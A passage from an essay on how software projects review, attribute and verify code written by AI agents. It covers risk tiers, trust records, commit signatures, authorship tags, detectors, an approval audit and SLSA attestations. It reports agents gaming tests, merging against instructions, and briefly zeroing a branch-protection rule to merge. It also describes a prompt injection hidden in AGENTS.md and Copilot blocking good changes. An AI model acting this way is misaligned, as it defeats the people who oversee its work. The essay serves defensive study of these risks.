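Agents make that duty harder to fulfil. If a 120-line change takes half an hour to read properly and an agent produces twenty a day, the developer needs ten hours to read them all. She has to submit fewer or read less carefully. In *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, Pogorelec (2026) similarly objects that Debian relies entirely on human review to address AI risk, although reading, running and discussing code are the first steps people skip as the volume grows. Even if the claim about risk is true of every line, a project could still become less safe because it merges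 more lines that nobody has read.

The usual reply is that long before AI, people signed for code they hadn't read, and that maintainers still know from the name on a patch whom to ask and whose next patch to distrust. This gives contributors who plan to stay a reason to be careful, but it does little to deter someone who will submit once and leave. The legal consequences are also mild, since the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty and a user harmed by a flaw will usually have no claim against the person who signed for it. In a volunteer project, "full responsibility" mostly means fixing the fault and losing other people's trust.

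An engineer at a company might lose her job over a flaw she missed because her manager expected her to approve code faster than she could read it. Holding her accountable for the code is fair only if she has the time to review it and the authority to reject it.

A project can add checks that don't depend on the signer's diligence and apply them to every patch, whoever wrote it. The Linux kernel has started to do this. In August, the developer Jakub Kicinski said that several leading models were examining each patch, partly to filter out nonexistent problems that individual models reported (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*).

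Maintainers can also ask the submitter a question that the patch description doesn't answer, such as what resets the count of failed logins. The *Human Responsible* template requires contributors to answer such questions themselves, in their own words. A quick, specific answer is some evidence that the submitter has read the code, though she could get it from the agent and rephrase it.

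## The case for judging the change and its evidence, not the author

A mistake in an online shop's login code can do more harm than one in its help pages, because it might let an attacker into a customer's account. Some teams decide how closely to review a change based on what it could break, what evidence comes with it and how earlier changes from the same account turned out. If an account keeps submitting an agent's careless work, its record will show that, but these teams don't review a change more or less strictly just because AI wrote it.

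These teams complain that requiring people to read everything produces a lot of approvals and much less reading. Vercel, a web hosting company, used to require a person's approval for every change to one of its largest repositories. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that over half of the pull requests were approved without a comment, and 18% were approved in under five minutes. Some of those reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to say. Even so, a spelling correction waited in the same queue as a change to payments, and the average wait was 29 hours.

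### Sorting changes by what they could break

A simple scheme has three tiers. Documentation merges after automated checks, ordinary code needs one reviewer, and authentication code or build scripts need a reviewer who knows that part of the system well. A team can write these rules into a file that software enforces. *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the example of a policy requiring two people for billing code and one for test data.

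At Ona, which sells coding agents, engineers may not assign the risk tier for their own changes, because they would be tempted to call everything low-risk. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists the conditions under which an AI agent can approve a change by itself. The change must have fewer than 1,000 lines and must not touch login and permission logic, database migrations, infrastructure and build settings, audit logs, or the files that define how programs exchange data.

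Vercel uses a model to label each change as high or low risk. The company tuned the model to err towards "high", but it still labels about 8% of security changes "low". Vercel also keeps a list of files that always need a human reviewer, which should catch some of these.

The number of lines in a change is a poor measure of its risk. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, notes that a 12-line database migration can lock a table of 50 million rows and stop the service, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may carry almost no risk. At North's company, Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, AI reviewers look for problems and a small conventional program then applies the rules. Any change to authentication, secrets or the approval rules themselves goes to a person, whatever the AI reviewers conclude.

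These rules also need technical enforcement. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) describes a repository where agents had a written instruction never to merge. One of them merged a change anyway on 24 September. Four days later Grazier enforced the instruction with a server permission, and no agent has merged since. Anthropic advises teams that want a human decision to name people as the owners of every file and require their approval for changes, because a bot's approval can count.

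### One line of script and 900 lines of documentation

Suppose a pull request changes one line in the shop's release script so that it downloads a compression tool from a new address. Whoever controls that address can put anything into every copy of the program the shop releases. Another pull request rewrites 900 lines of the user manual. A human and an agent each submit both changes, and all the tests pass.

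| Change | Author | Ona | Vercel | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line of the release script | Human | A person must approve | A person must approve | A person must approve |
| One line of the release script | Agent | A person must approve | A person must approve | A person must approve |
| 900 lines of documentation | Human | AI can approve; a person merges | AI can approve | AI can approve |
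| 900 lines of documentation | Agent | AI can approve; a person merges | AI can approve | AI can approve; a person must merge |

All three companies would give the single line in the script more attention than the 900 lines in the manual, as long as their rules classify the script as infrastructure. A list of protected files might not include a script in an unexpected folder. At Ona, the manual is only just short enough to skip human review, and a person would have to review it if it were a hundred lines longer.

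Authorship still matters in some cases. Rewind requires a person to merge an agent's change, so that somebody is accountable for it. Vercel never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, human or not. Meta's RADAR would apply different risk limits to the two versions of the manual.

"Documentation" isn't always harmless either. Copilot's reviewer now reads a file named AGENTS.md and follows relevant instructions in it (GitHub, 2026). An attacker could hide an instruction there to ignore download addresses, then submit the change to the release script a week later. The owner of an agent named Bob has a rule for this. According to timetobuildbob's *Autonomous PR Management*, Bob can merge ordinary documentation itself, but a person must review any document that steers its future behaviour. A file's review tier should therefore depend on its type and on who or what will act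 on it.

### What happened to the changes nobody read

The most useful published results come from Vercel, which merged 671 low-risk changes without human review and reverted none of them. This suggests a true revert rate below about 0.6%. Vercel reverted two of another 513 low-risk changes that people did review. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so the two groups may have differed beforehand, and a difference of two reverts is too small to mean much. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

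At Meta, Adams and colleagues found that changes reviewed by RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so those changes should cause fewer incidents even if its AI reviewer contributes nothing. A fair test would randomly assign half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and the rest to RADAR.

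Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the customer service company approves over 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI both wrote and approved 497 changes that were released. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. However, agents now drive over 93% of its pull requests, so the human-written changes are unusual and may include the hardest or most urgent jobs. Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage, but that would be true of any company where people used to approve everything.

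Other teams mostly report speed. Ona's median time from opening a change to first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes for changes that AI approved. Rewind found no reverts or incidents linked to its bot's approvals, but its figures cover only a week of silent trials and a week of live use.

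This is fairly good evidence that a company can stop reading its safest changes without breaking its service more often. It is much weaker evidence about security, because a team reverts a change when it notices something wrong, and a vulnerability can sit in working code for years before anyone notices. The code's authors were also mostly the companies' own staff and agents, so the results are little evidence of how well the tiers would work against someone trying to get around them.

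### Trust that an account can earn

Open source projects receive changes from strangers and can't rely on an employment contract. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people vouched for by someone it trusts. Projects can also block contributors by "denouncing" them. Willison (2026) describes Vouch as a response to the flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests. According to the tool's description, copied by Ecosyste.ms, the effort of submitting a change no longer shows that a contributor deserves trust, so projects should record trust explicitly.

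Vouching for an account doesn't show how its owner writes code. According to Robertson's *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?* (2026), Hashimoto's terminal program, Ghostty, uses Vouch, but its maintainers still ask contributors which AI tool they used and how, and expect them to explain their code. The maintainers apparently don't consider a vouch a substitute for this information.

Agents can earn trust too, as RADAR's recipes do. If two recipes make identical edits but Meta has often reverted changes from one of them, it will block that recipe and let the other continue. Bob's owner let it merge its own low-risk changes from 10 March 2026, with a log of each merge. timetobuildbob, in *Earning Merge Authority*, reports no bad merges afterwards, though over a short period. At PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, maintainers have enough standing that an AI reviewer can approve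 their own pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

A good record is evidence of care, but a patient attacker can have one as well. Suppose 1,000 newcomers include 800 careful contributors, 199 careless ones and one attacker who behaves perfectly for now. A careful contributor leaves a serious flaw in 2% of changes and a careless one in 10%. The project notices every flaw and grants extra trust after 50 clean changes in a row. If each contributor gets one attempt, the expected numbers who pass are

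800 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 291 careful contributors, 199 × 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 1 careless contributor, and the attacker.

Among contributors trusted for their record, the share who are careless has fallen from one in five to about one in 290, while the share who are attackers has risen from one in 1,000 to about one in 290. Selecting people by their record has therefore reduced the risk of accidents but slightly increased the risk of attacks. The person behind the XZ backdoor of 2024 spent about two years earning a maintainer's trust and then hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. Agents make this kind of preparation faster, since they can produce 50 useful small fixes in an afternoon.

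Defenders of earned trust can limit it to the kind of work that earned it. After fifty corrections to the manual, an account might be allowed to merge the next one unread, but it shouldn't get any freedom to change the release script. RADAR's recipes follow this principle, because each earns trust for one narrow job. A general reputation score has no such limit. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the developer rosslazer combined projects' public lists into a score for each user, giving more weight to popular projects, and planned to let Vouch use it to approve contributors automatically. This would spare honest newcomers from starting again in every project, but it would also let an attacker earn trust where the standards are lowest and use it elsewhere.

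### Merging on automated checks alone

A three-person team at StrongDM, whose software controls access to other companies' systems, went furthest by deciding that people should neither write nor review the code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that agents write the code, run the checks and keep revising until the results are good enough.

Ordinary tests weren't enough. Agents sometimes passed a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match its mistakes. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which described what a user should be able to do, and often stored them outside the code. A model judges how many attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. The team built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive so that it could run thousands of scenarios an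 hour.

Hidden scenarios make cheating harder, but they can't test for a danger nobody thought of. An average can also hide a serious failure. If 980 of 1,000 login attempts satisfy the user, the other 20 might be slow pages or successful break-ins. And if agents misunderstood how Slack handles permissions when they built the imitation, they may have made the same mistake in the product, and testing one against the other wouldn't reveal it. McCarthy gives no defect rates, so StrongDM's example shows that a team can work this way but not that the software is safe.

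Other automated checks miss different bugs. Static analysis searches code for dangerous patterns without running it, and might catch a login form that passes a customer's text straight into a database command. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. It is good at finding a strange username that crashes the login page, but it won't flag an attacker logging in normally unless someone has defined that as an error.

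A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. For the login lock, a developer might require that after five failed attempts on an account, no sequence of requests allows a sixth within fifteen minutes. A small, trusted program then checks each step of a proof that the code meets this requirement. This would expose a counter that resets when an attacker requests a new password, even if nobody had thought to test for it. A valid proof holds even if an attacker wrote it, so the author wouldn't matter to that one question.

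But the requirement concerns one account at a time. An attacker could try one common password on each of 100,000 accounts and never trigger the lock, and the proof would still be correct. Someone has to read the requirement and ask what it leaves out. That takes much less work than reading 120 lines of code, but more knowledge of how attackers behave. A proof about the source code would also not have detected Thompson's altered compiler. Attestations can add evidence about which checks and build steps ran, but they can't supply a missing requirement.

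An AI reviewer might notice the gap because it isn't limited to a fixed list of tests, unless it shares the author model's blind spots. Using a reviewer from another company should help with that. Rewind tried making Copilot's review a required second check, but Copilot blocked good changes by posting messages that it couldn't review them. Rewind now treats its comments as advice. This suggests that requiring an independent reviewer can cause practical problems, even if a better one would have been worth keeping.

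Teams that merge unread code often rely on being able to undo it. Intercom's changes reach users 12 minutes after merging on average, and the engineer responsible watches for trouble and rolls back if necessary. Rolling back works well for a broken button, but it doesn't recover a customer's stolen data, and a library that thousands of companies have already downloaded is hard to recall. The case for merging unread code is therefore strongest where mistakes are visible and reversible.

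Review also helps establish who is responsible for a change and spreads knowledge within a team, which checks on the code can't do. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's practice upends how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Ona addresses this by having a person press the merge button, which gives auditors a name but doesn't show that the person understood the change. The developer ezyang (2025) thinks a team exists to keep a shared idea of what the system should do, and wants code review to serve that purpose. Engineers at Vercel still requested or gave reviews on 43% of low-risk changes after reviews became optional for them, partly to share knowledge.

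A team could keep some of this benefit by having people read a random sample of the changes that its checks would let through. The sample would need to include changes from trusted accounts and from the lowest tier, because an attacker would expect nobody to look there. The team could also use the sample to estimate how many flaws its checks miss, which it can't do by counting reverts.

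## Whether commit signatures and authorship tags can show who wrote the code

Rust's cap on AI-written merges and Meta's separate risk limits for humans and bots only work if the project knows who wrote each change. Git, which most projects use to store their code and its history, records a name for every commit but doesn't verify it. Signatures can show which key signed a commit, login records can show which account uploaded it, and tags can sometimes show that an agent took part, but none of them can show that a person wrote the code.

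### Names that anyone can type

Every Git commit has an author field for whoever made the edits and a committer field for whoever recorded them as a commit. They are usually the same person, but when a Linux maintainer accepts a patch by email, the commit can name the sender as author and the maintainer as committer. Both fields are plain text that Git fills in from the settings on the developer's machine, and she can change these to any name and email address, including a colleague's.

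GitHub then tries to match the email address to an account. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, a field-by-field guide to what a commit page does and doesn't verify, explains that the picture and profile link come from the email address. Anyone who enters a famous developer's address can therefore make that developer's picture appear on the commit, and can fake the date just as easily.

In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues examined how easily someone can impersonate a contributor. They uploaded a commit to their own test repository under the name of Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating libraries, and GitHub displayed it like a real Dependabot commit. They then collected 25.9 million commits from 50,328 open source projects, each with at least five other packages depending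 on it.

Git has a third role, the pusher, who uploads the commit. GitHub can identify the pusher's account because pushing requires logging in. Its public log went back only 90 days, so the researchers could compare pushers with authors and committers in only 7,546 of the projects. In 85.9% of these, at least one commit named someone other than its pusher.

That percentage is an upper limit on the projects where such a forgery could blend in, and most of the mismatches are probably innocent. One JetBrains project has a bot that commits and uploads its developers' work. Only 30.1% of the uploaded commits had the same account in all three roles, so a team that treated every mismatch as a warning would mostly investigate its own bots and maintainers.

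The study also found that a GitHub user could add an email address to her account without proving that she owned it. If no other account had claimed the address, GitHub would credit her with every old commit that carried it. About 3 million commits in the dataset had no linked account. The paper reports 573,043 claimable addresses, but this appears to be the count of all valid addresses in the dataset, including those already linked to an account, so the real number must be lower.

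### What a signature proves

Suppose the developer who built the login lock signs her commit. Git assembles the commit's contents, which include references to the exact state of the files and to the previous commit, the author and committer fields, and the message. Her signing program computes a hash of these contents, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. It then uses her private key, a secret that normally stays on her machine, to turn the hash into a signature, which Git stores in the commit. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the contents. If the signature is valid, someone with access to the private key signed exactly this commit.

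GitHub checks signatures for its users and shows a "Verified" badge if the signature is valid, the public key is registered to an account, and the account's owner has confirmed the committer's email address. Holtgrave and colleagues examined more than a million signatures of the most common type, PGP, and found that 82% passed GitHub's check. The most frequent reason for failure was that the user had never uploaded the public key, and only 212 signatures were actually invalid.

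GitHub's "Verified" badge applies to the committer. The author field is part of the signed contents, so changing it later breaks the signature, but the name may already be false when the commit is signed. A developer can name a colleague as the author and sign the commit with her own key. If the colleague has turned on GitHub's optional vigilant mode, GitHub marks that commit "Partially verified" and marks unsigned commits in the colleague's name "Unverified".

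GitHub also signs commits itself when people make them on its website, for instance by editing a file in the browser. These made up nearly three-quarters of the signed commits in the study. Users had signed only 5.0% of the commits made outside the website, and 95.4% of committers had never signed one. Signing has become more common, and about half of the commits from 2023 were signed, but GitHub itself added many of those signatures. An unsigned commit is suspicious only if the person it names signs all their commits, which 2.0% of committers did.

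A platform signature can also replace a developer's. Many projects use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one new commit without the original signatures. If someone merges on the GitHub website, GitHub signs the new commit. The "Verified" badge in the project's main history may then show only that GitHub carried out the merge.

A coding agent that runs commands on a developer's machine can often produce a valid signature with the keys stored there. Holtgrave and colleagues analysed 55 pieces of online security advice, 19 of which recommended setting Git to sign every commit automatically. If a developer follows this advice and then lets an agent commit for her, her signature may end up on code she has never seen. She could keep the key on a device that requires a touch for each signature, but the signature would then prove only that somebody touched the device.

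### Who uploaded the commit

In October 2026, GitHub began keeping a lasting record of which account pushed, or uploaded, a commit. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) explains that an attacker who takes over a minor account could otherwise forge commits that appear to come from a trusted maintainer. GitHub now shows the pusher next to the author and committer. Projects can also turn on a rule, "Committer must match pusher", which rejects an upload unless the pusher has verified the committer's email address. So far, both features are available only to Enterprise customers who ask to join the trial.

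The rule makes impersonation harder, but projects where bots or maintainers upload other people's commits would have to change how they work or make exceptions. The rule also doesn't check the author field. And if an agent commits and uploads code with a developer's settings and login, the committer and pusher match whether she or the agent wrote it.

| Signal | Key | Account | Person | Writer of the code |
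|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and committer fields | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, since anyone can type a name | Nothing |
| Developer's valid signature | Someone with access to the key signed this exact commit | The key is registered to this account | Nothing, if another person or an agent can use the key | Nothing |
| GitHub's own signature | GitHub's key signed this exact commit | Someone or something made the commit while logged in to GitHub | Nothing | Nothing |
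| Record of the pusher | Nothing | This account uploaded the commit | Nothing, if another person or an agent can use the login | Nothing |
| Tag naming an AI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A claim that an AI took part, which may be wrong |

Signing still stops people from altering a commit or using someone else's name unnoticed, as its designers intended. But a developer who signs a model's code under her own name does neither, so her signature doesn't show that a model wrote the code.

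### Tags that credit an AI

Most AI labels are tags at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that agents usually name the developer as the author and add themselves as co-author, although some add a line such as "Generated by" and a few appear as the author. GitHub's cloud-based Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A co-author tag can therefore name either the AI or the human.

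Since March 2026, these Copilot commits have also linked to the full log of the agent's session, so a reviewer can see what the agent did and why. The log is much better evidence than a tag because someone can check it. It shows that an agent produced the change, but not whether a person edited the code in a later commit. A developer who writes code by hand leaves no comparable record of writing it.

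Some projects ask for more detail than a tag can easily hold. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes the policy of the picoclaw project, which requires contributors to say whether a pull request is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated with significant human changes, or mostly human-written. The login lock, which the developer partly rewrote, would probably belong in the middle category, but a tag would record only that an AI was involved.

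Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* argues against using "Co-authored-by" for AI at all, because the tag is for sharing credit between people. It recommends "Assisted-by", which the Linux kernel has since dropped.

Attested Delivery also describes a case in which the labels were false. Version 1.117 of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, began adding Copilot as a co-author by default. A bug made the editor credit Copilot with code completions that came from elsewhere, even for developers who had turned off its AI features. The editor added the line without showing it to them. Microsoft admits in its release history, which Attested Delivery quotes, that testing had missed the bug. Microsoft turned the default off in version 1.118 and released permanent fixes in 1.119. TechRadar traces the problem to a change made in March 2026 and reports that developers complained on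 Reddit and other forums.

The maintainers of attrs close any pull request that names an LLM as a co-author, so a false tag from the bug could have led them to reject a patch written by hand. Anyone counting Copilot's commits that spring would also have counted some work by people who had refused to use it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that a contributor can name any co-author she likes, so tags can also be deliberately false.

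### AI use that leaves no tag

Missing tags are a bigger problem than false ones. Whether a commit has a tag depends heavily on the tool and its settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that users of Anthropic's Claude Code can replace its tag with any text, and that users of Cursor, another coding agent, can turn its tag off. Among the 13,617 commits mentioning AI tools in *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), the odds that a commit openly credited the AI were 27 times higher for Claude than for Copilot. Much of that difference probably comes from what each tool adds by default, so it is weak evidence of how honest their users are.

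The number of agent commits found also depends on the search method. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits with traces of Claude Code in data up to October 2025. Searching only for commits made under the agent's own identity would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, because the rest were under developers' names and mentioned the agent only in a line of the commit message. Both totals omit commits with no trace, and nobody knows how many there are.

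Some projects tell their coding agents not to disclose that AI was used. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular repositories and found that about a quarter contained instruction files for coding agents. Among those with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting the AI, about twice as many as required it. For pull requests, more required disclosure (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%). Like the kernel's maintainers, some of these projects may want the information during review but not in the permanent history. The percentages are rough, because a model classified the rules and a human reviewer often disagreed with its choice of topic.

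Asking for disclosure doesn't reliably produce it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects that all ask contributors to disclose AI use in pull requests. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed it. Among 11 quantum computing projects, three of which ask, the median was 0.43%. The true rate of AI use in these projects is unknown, but it is probably higher, since GitHub attributed over 40% of pull requests in September 2026 to agents. A single contributor can also distort the figures. In one project, half of the year's commits disclosed AI use, but one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

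People may also disclose AI use outside the commit. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no AI co-author tags in 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course, although some students mentioned AI in ordinary prose. A squash merge can also discard a tag that a contributor added.

An AI authorship tag is fairly good evidence that an AI took part, but a missing tag is almost no evidence that one didn't. A project can reasonably use tags to decide which changes get an extra review checklist. But if it reviewed untagged changes less closely, on the assumption that humans wrote them, it would also relax its checks on code from every agent whose user had turned the tag off.

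### Guessing from the code

If contributors don't say whether they used AI, a reviewer can try to tell from the change itself. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and over 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. The commits had no tags, and nothing in the repository could settle the disagreement.

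Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could do better. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and used tags and accounts to identify those made by five agents. They then removed these identifying marks and trained detectors to tell the agents' commits from the rest. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector ranked the agent's as more likely to be AI-written about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At that rate, no more than 33% of the commits that a detector flagged were labelled as an agent's.

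The two figures are compatible because human commits were far more common. Suppose 590 of 10,000 commits come from agents, and a detector catches 60% of these but also flags 7.6% of the human ones. It will flag 354 agent commits and about 715 human ones, so about a third of its flags will be correct. If agents wrote 40% of the commits and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the share of correct flags would rise to 84%. But the share of agents' work among the commits it passed as human would also rise, from under 3% to 22%.

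Some of the commits counted as false alarms may also have been written with AI, since the study labeled a commit "human" whenever it had no recognized sign of AI. But the detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's messages typically had 73 words and human ones 10, so a developer could remove much of the evidence by asking for shorter messages. When tested on Claude Code's commits without having trained on any, one of the detectors did barely better than chance.

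Other detectors examine only the code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained one version of a language model on AI-written files and another on human-written files, then measured for which version each piece of a new file was more predictable. They tested the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which people had almost certainly written. It wrongly flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of them as AI-written, depending on the version of the detector. The rate varied by programming language and was about ten times higher in the worst case, so a single threshold would be unfair to people who write in less common languages.

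Setting the threshold to flag only 1% of human files limited the best versions to finding 48.4% of the files that AI had written or changed. They did well when a model had written the whole file, but much worse when it had filled gaps in a person's code, which is closer to how many developers work.

Identifying which lines were AI-written was harder still, with a false positive rate of 17.33% per line. If the developer had written all 120 lines of the login lock herself, a tool with that error rate would mark about 21 of them as AI-written, and a reviewer might well believe it.

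The published results leave the effect of light editing uncertain. When Xu and colleagues had a version of their detector ignore comments, the explanatory notes that programmers leave in code, the share of AI-involved files it caught fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. The experiment did not test edited files, but it suggests that deleting or rewriting comments could hide a lot of AI-written code. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), comments misled a different detector in the opposite direction. It misclassified GPT-4's heavily commented code as a human-written tutorial and flagged a person's one-line function as AI-written, partly because the function had no comments.

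Detectors also struggle with code unlike the code they trained on. *AICD Bench* (2026) reports that existing methods do poorly on unfamiliar models, programming languages and kinds of software. One version of Xu and colleagues' detector caught 14.5% of the AI-involved files in another research group's collection, with the false positive rate held at 1%. After training on examples from that collection, it caught 94.0%. A project can't easily train a detector this way for models that haven't been released yet.

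A detector might still help a maintainer decide which pull requests to look at first, since a mistake there wastes only a little time. Using its score to accuse a contributor or waive a review would be much harder to justify.

### Approvals in a person's name

Many review rules also depend on who approved a change. At Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, every change to the main code needed approval from an account other than the author's. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, audited its records and found that agents had given some of these approvals while logged in as Manji.

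The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside review of how a firm protects its customers' data, and wanted to use the approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change. Manji compared GitHub's records of 786 pull requests merged from July to October 2026 with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. On 3 October the rule came into force without exceptions. From then on, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding those by a bot that updates libraries, had a valid approval and a passing test. But 71 of them (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

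The team had meant to work this way. One agent reviewed a colleague's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the latest version, and submitted the approval. Sometimes Manji had made the decision and the agent only passed it on, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which cases were which, so nobody can now establish who decided each of the 71 approvals. In 57 of them, the change also carried signs of an agent's work, so one agent may have written it and another approved it while GitHub's record showed two people.

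The other 192 merges cannot count as human-reviewed either. They had approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer said that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post.

Authorship labels did no better at the company. Manji linked 657 of the pull requests to agents, but only 229 had an explicit mark. The other 428 came from Manji's account with no mark. Manji could check 342 of those 428 against the transcripts, and an agent had opened 330 of the 342. A rule that relied on visible labels would have missed about two-thirds of the pull requests linked to agents.

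Because the agents shared Manji's login, they could also change the rules meant to restrain them. On 29 September, before the stricter period began, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions didn't reliably restrain the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

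The audit covers one company with three engineers, so it can't show how common such approvals are elsewhere. The stricter period lasted only two weeks, and Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. Still, this one well-documented case shows that a project can have a perfect record of two-person review and no evidence that a second person decided anything. GitHub's rule that a developer can't approve work she requested from Copilot wouldn't have helped, because these agents had no accounts of their own.

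Manji recommends giving each agent its own account, counting only people's approvals, and preventing agents from using credentials that can approve changes or alter the rules. The company hadn't yet done this when Manji finished the paper. Separate accounts would make it much clearer when an agent had approved something, as long as people didn't lend the agents their logins again. The accounts still wouldn't show how carefully a person had read the code. When Manji asked the engineers whether they read every changed line in agents' pull requests, one replied, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

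## What SLSA attestations prove about source and builds

GitHub's records at Bashi AI were complete, but they couldn't show whether a person or an agent had decided to approve a change. An attestation turns records like these into a signed, machine-readable statement that outsiders can check. The signature makes the statement hard to alter, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the original record.

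SLSA is both a specification and the open source project that maintains it. The specification grades controls and recommends formats for attestations. Its first draft covered source code and builds, but version 1.0 covered only builds. Version 1.2 added source code back, and SLSA (2025) published a release candidate of it for comment in November 2025.

### The parts of an attestation

As SLSA's *Software attestations* explains, an attestation has a subject, a claim about that subject and a signature. For the login lock, the subject might be a commit, identified by its hash, and the claim might be that two people approved the commit before it reached the main branch. The platform that hosts the code would sign the attestation.

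A commit signature shows that someone with the key signed the commit, but not whether they meant "I wrote this" or "I approve this". An attestation states the claim explicitly, so one key can sign different claims. The signature still shows only who made the claim, not whether it is true, so a platform with wrong records will sign wrong attestations.

An attestation offers protection only when it is checked. The build system can check it when fetching the source, the package registry when a developer uploads a package, or the user's software when downloading one. SLSA's *Source* guide to verification tells the checker to start with a list of trusted signers and how far to trust each. For example, a cautious user may trust a platform only up to Level 2 even if it claims Level 3. The checker then compares the repository, branch and level with what it expected, because a valid attestation may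 belong to another project.

### Three levels for builds

The levels in SLSA's *Build* track describe how hard it is to tamper with a build or to lie about it.

At Level 1, a package comes with provenance, a record of how the project built it. Anyone can forge this record, but it helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that was never pushed to the project's repository. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance, which protects the package from tampering after the build. Forging the record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. At Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing its signing key, so that most attackers couldn't forge the record.

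None of the levels rates the code itself or the tools and libraries used in the build. If Thompson's altered compiler were one of those tools, a Level 3 platform would still run it and sign an accurate record of the build.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers. According to an analysis by SLSA, a badly configured workflow had run an outsider's code with the project's privileges. This let the attackers contaminate stored files that the release process reused. Their code then ran inside a genuine release and published packages under the project's identity.

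The packages carried valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. The packages had come from TanStack's release process while the attackers' code was running inside it, so the attestations were good evidence of where the packages came from but no evidence that they were safe.

Several reports said the attestations met Build Level 3. SLSA corrected this, explaining that the provenance built into npm, the registry that distributed the packages, reaches Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent one build from contaminating stored files that another will use, and must keep the signing identity away from the build's own steps. SLSA concludes that such a platform would have blocked this route. SLSA has an interest in that conclusion, because otherwise its highest build level failed. But version 1.2 of its specification explicitly prohibits this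 kind of contamination, and the text hasn't changed since the November 2025 release candidate.

Level 2 stops an attacker who registers an impostor package and can't produce provenance from the real repository, but not one who gets inside the release process. According to SLSA, users at Level 2 have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the platform instead. A coding agent with permission to edit the release workflow should count as one of those developers. Even Level 3 can leave a few people with a lot of power. On GitHub, projects currently reach it by using a shared workflow, so users must trust whoever controls that workflow.

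Checking the attestations more carefully would not have protected users, because the repository and workflow were the expected ones. A better clue was that both release runs had ended in failure. The project's tests had found a problem, but the attackers had already published the packages. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

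Another defence is for an independent organization to build the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce an identical file, a contaminated package won't match the clean one. This works only if the second organization doesn't share the weakness that let the attackers into the first.

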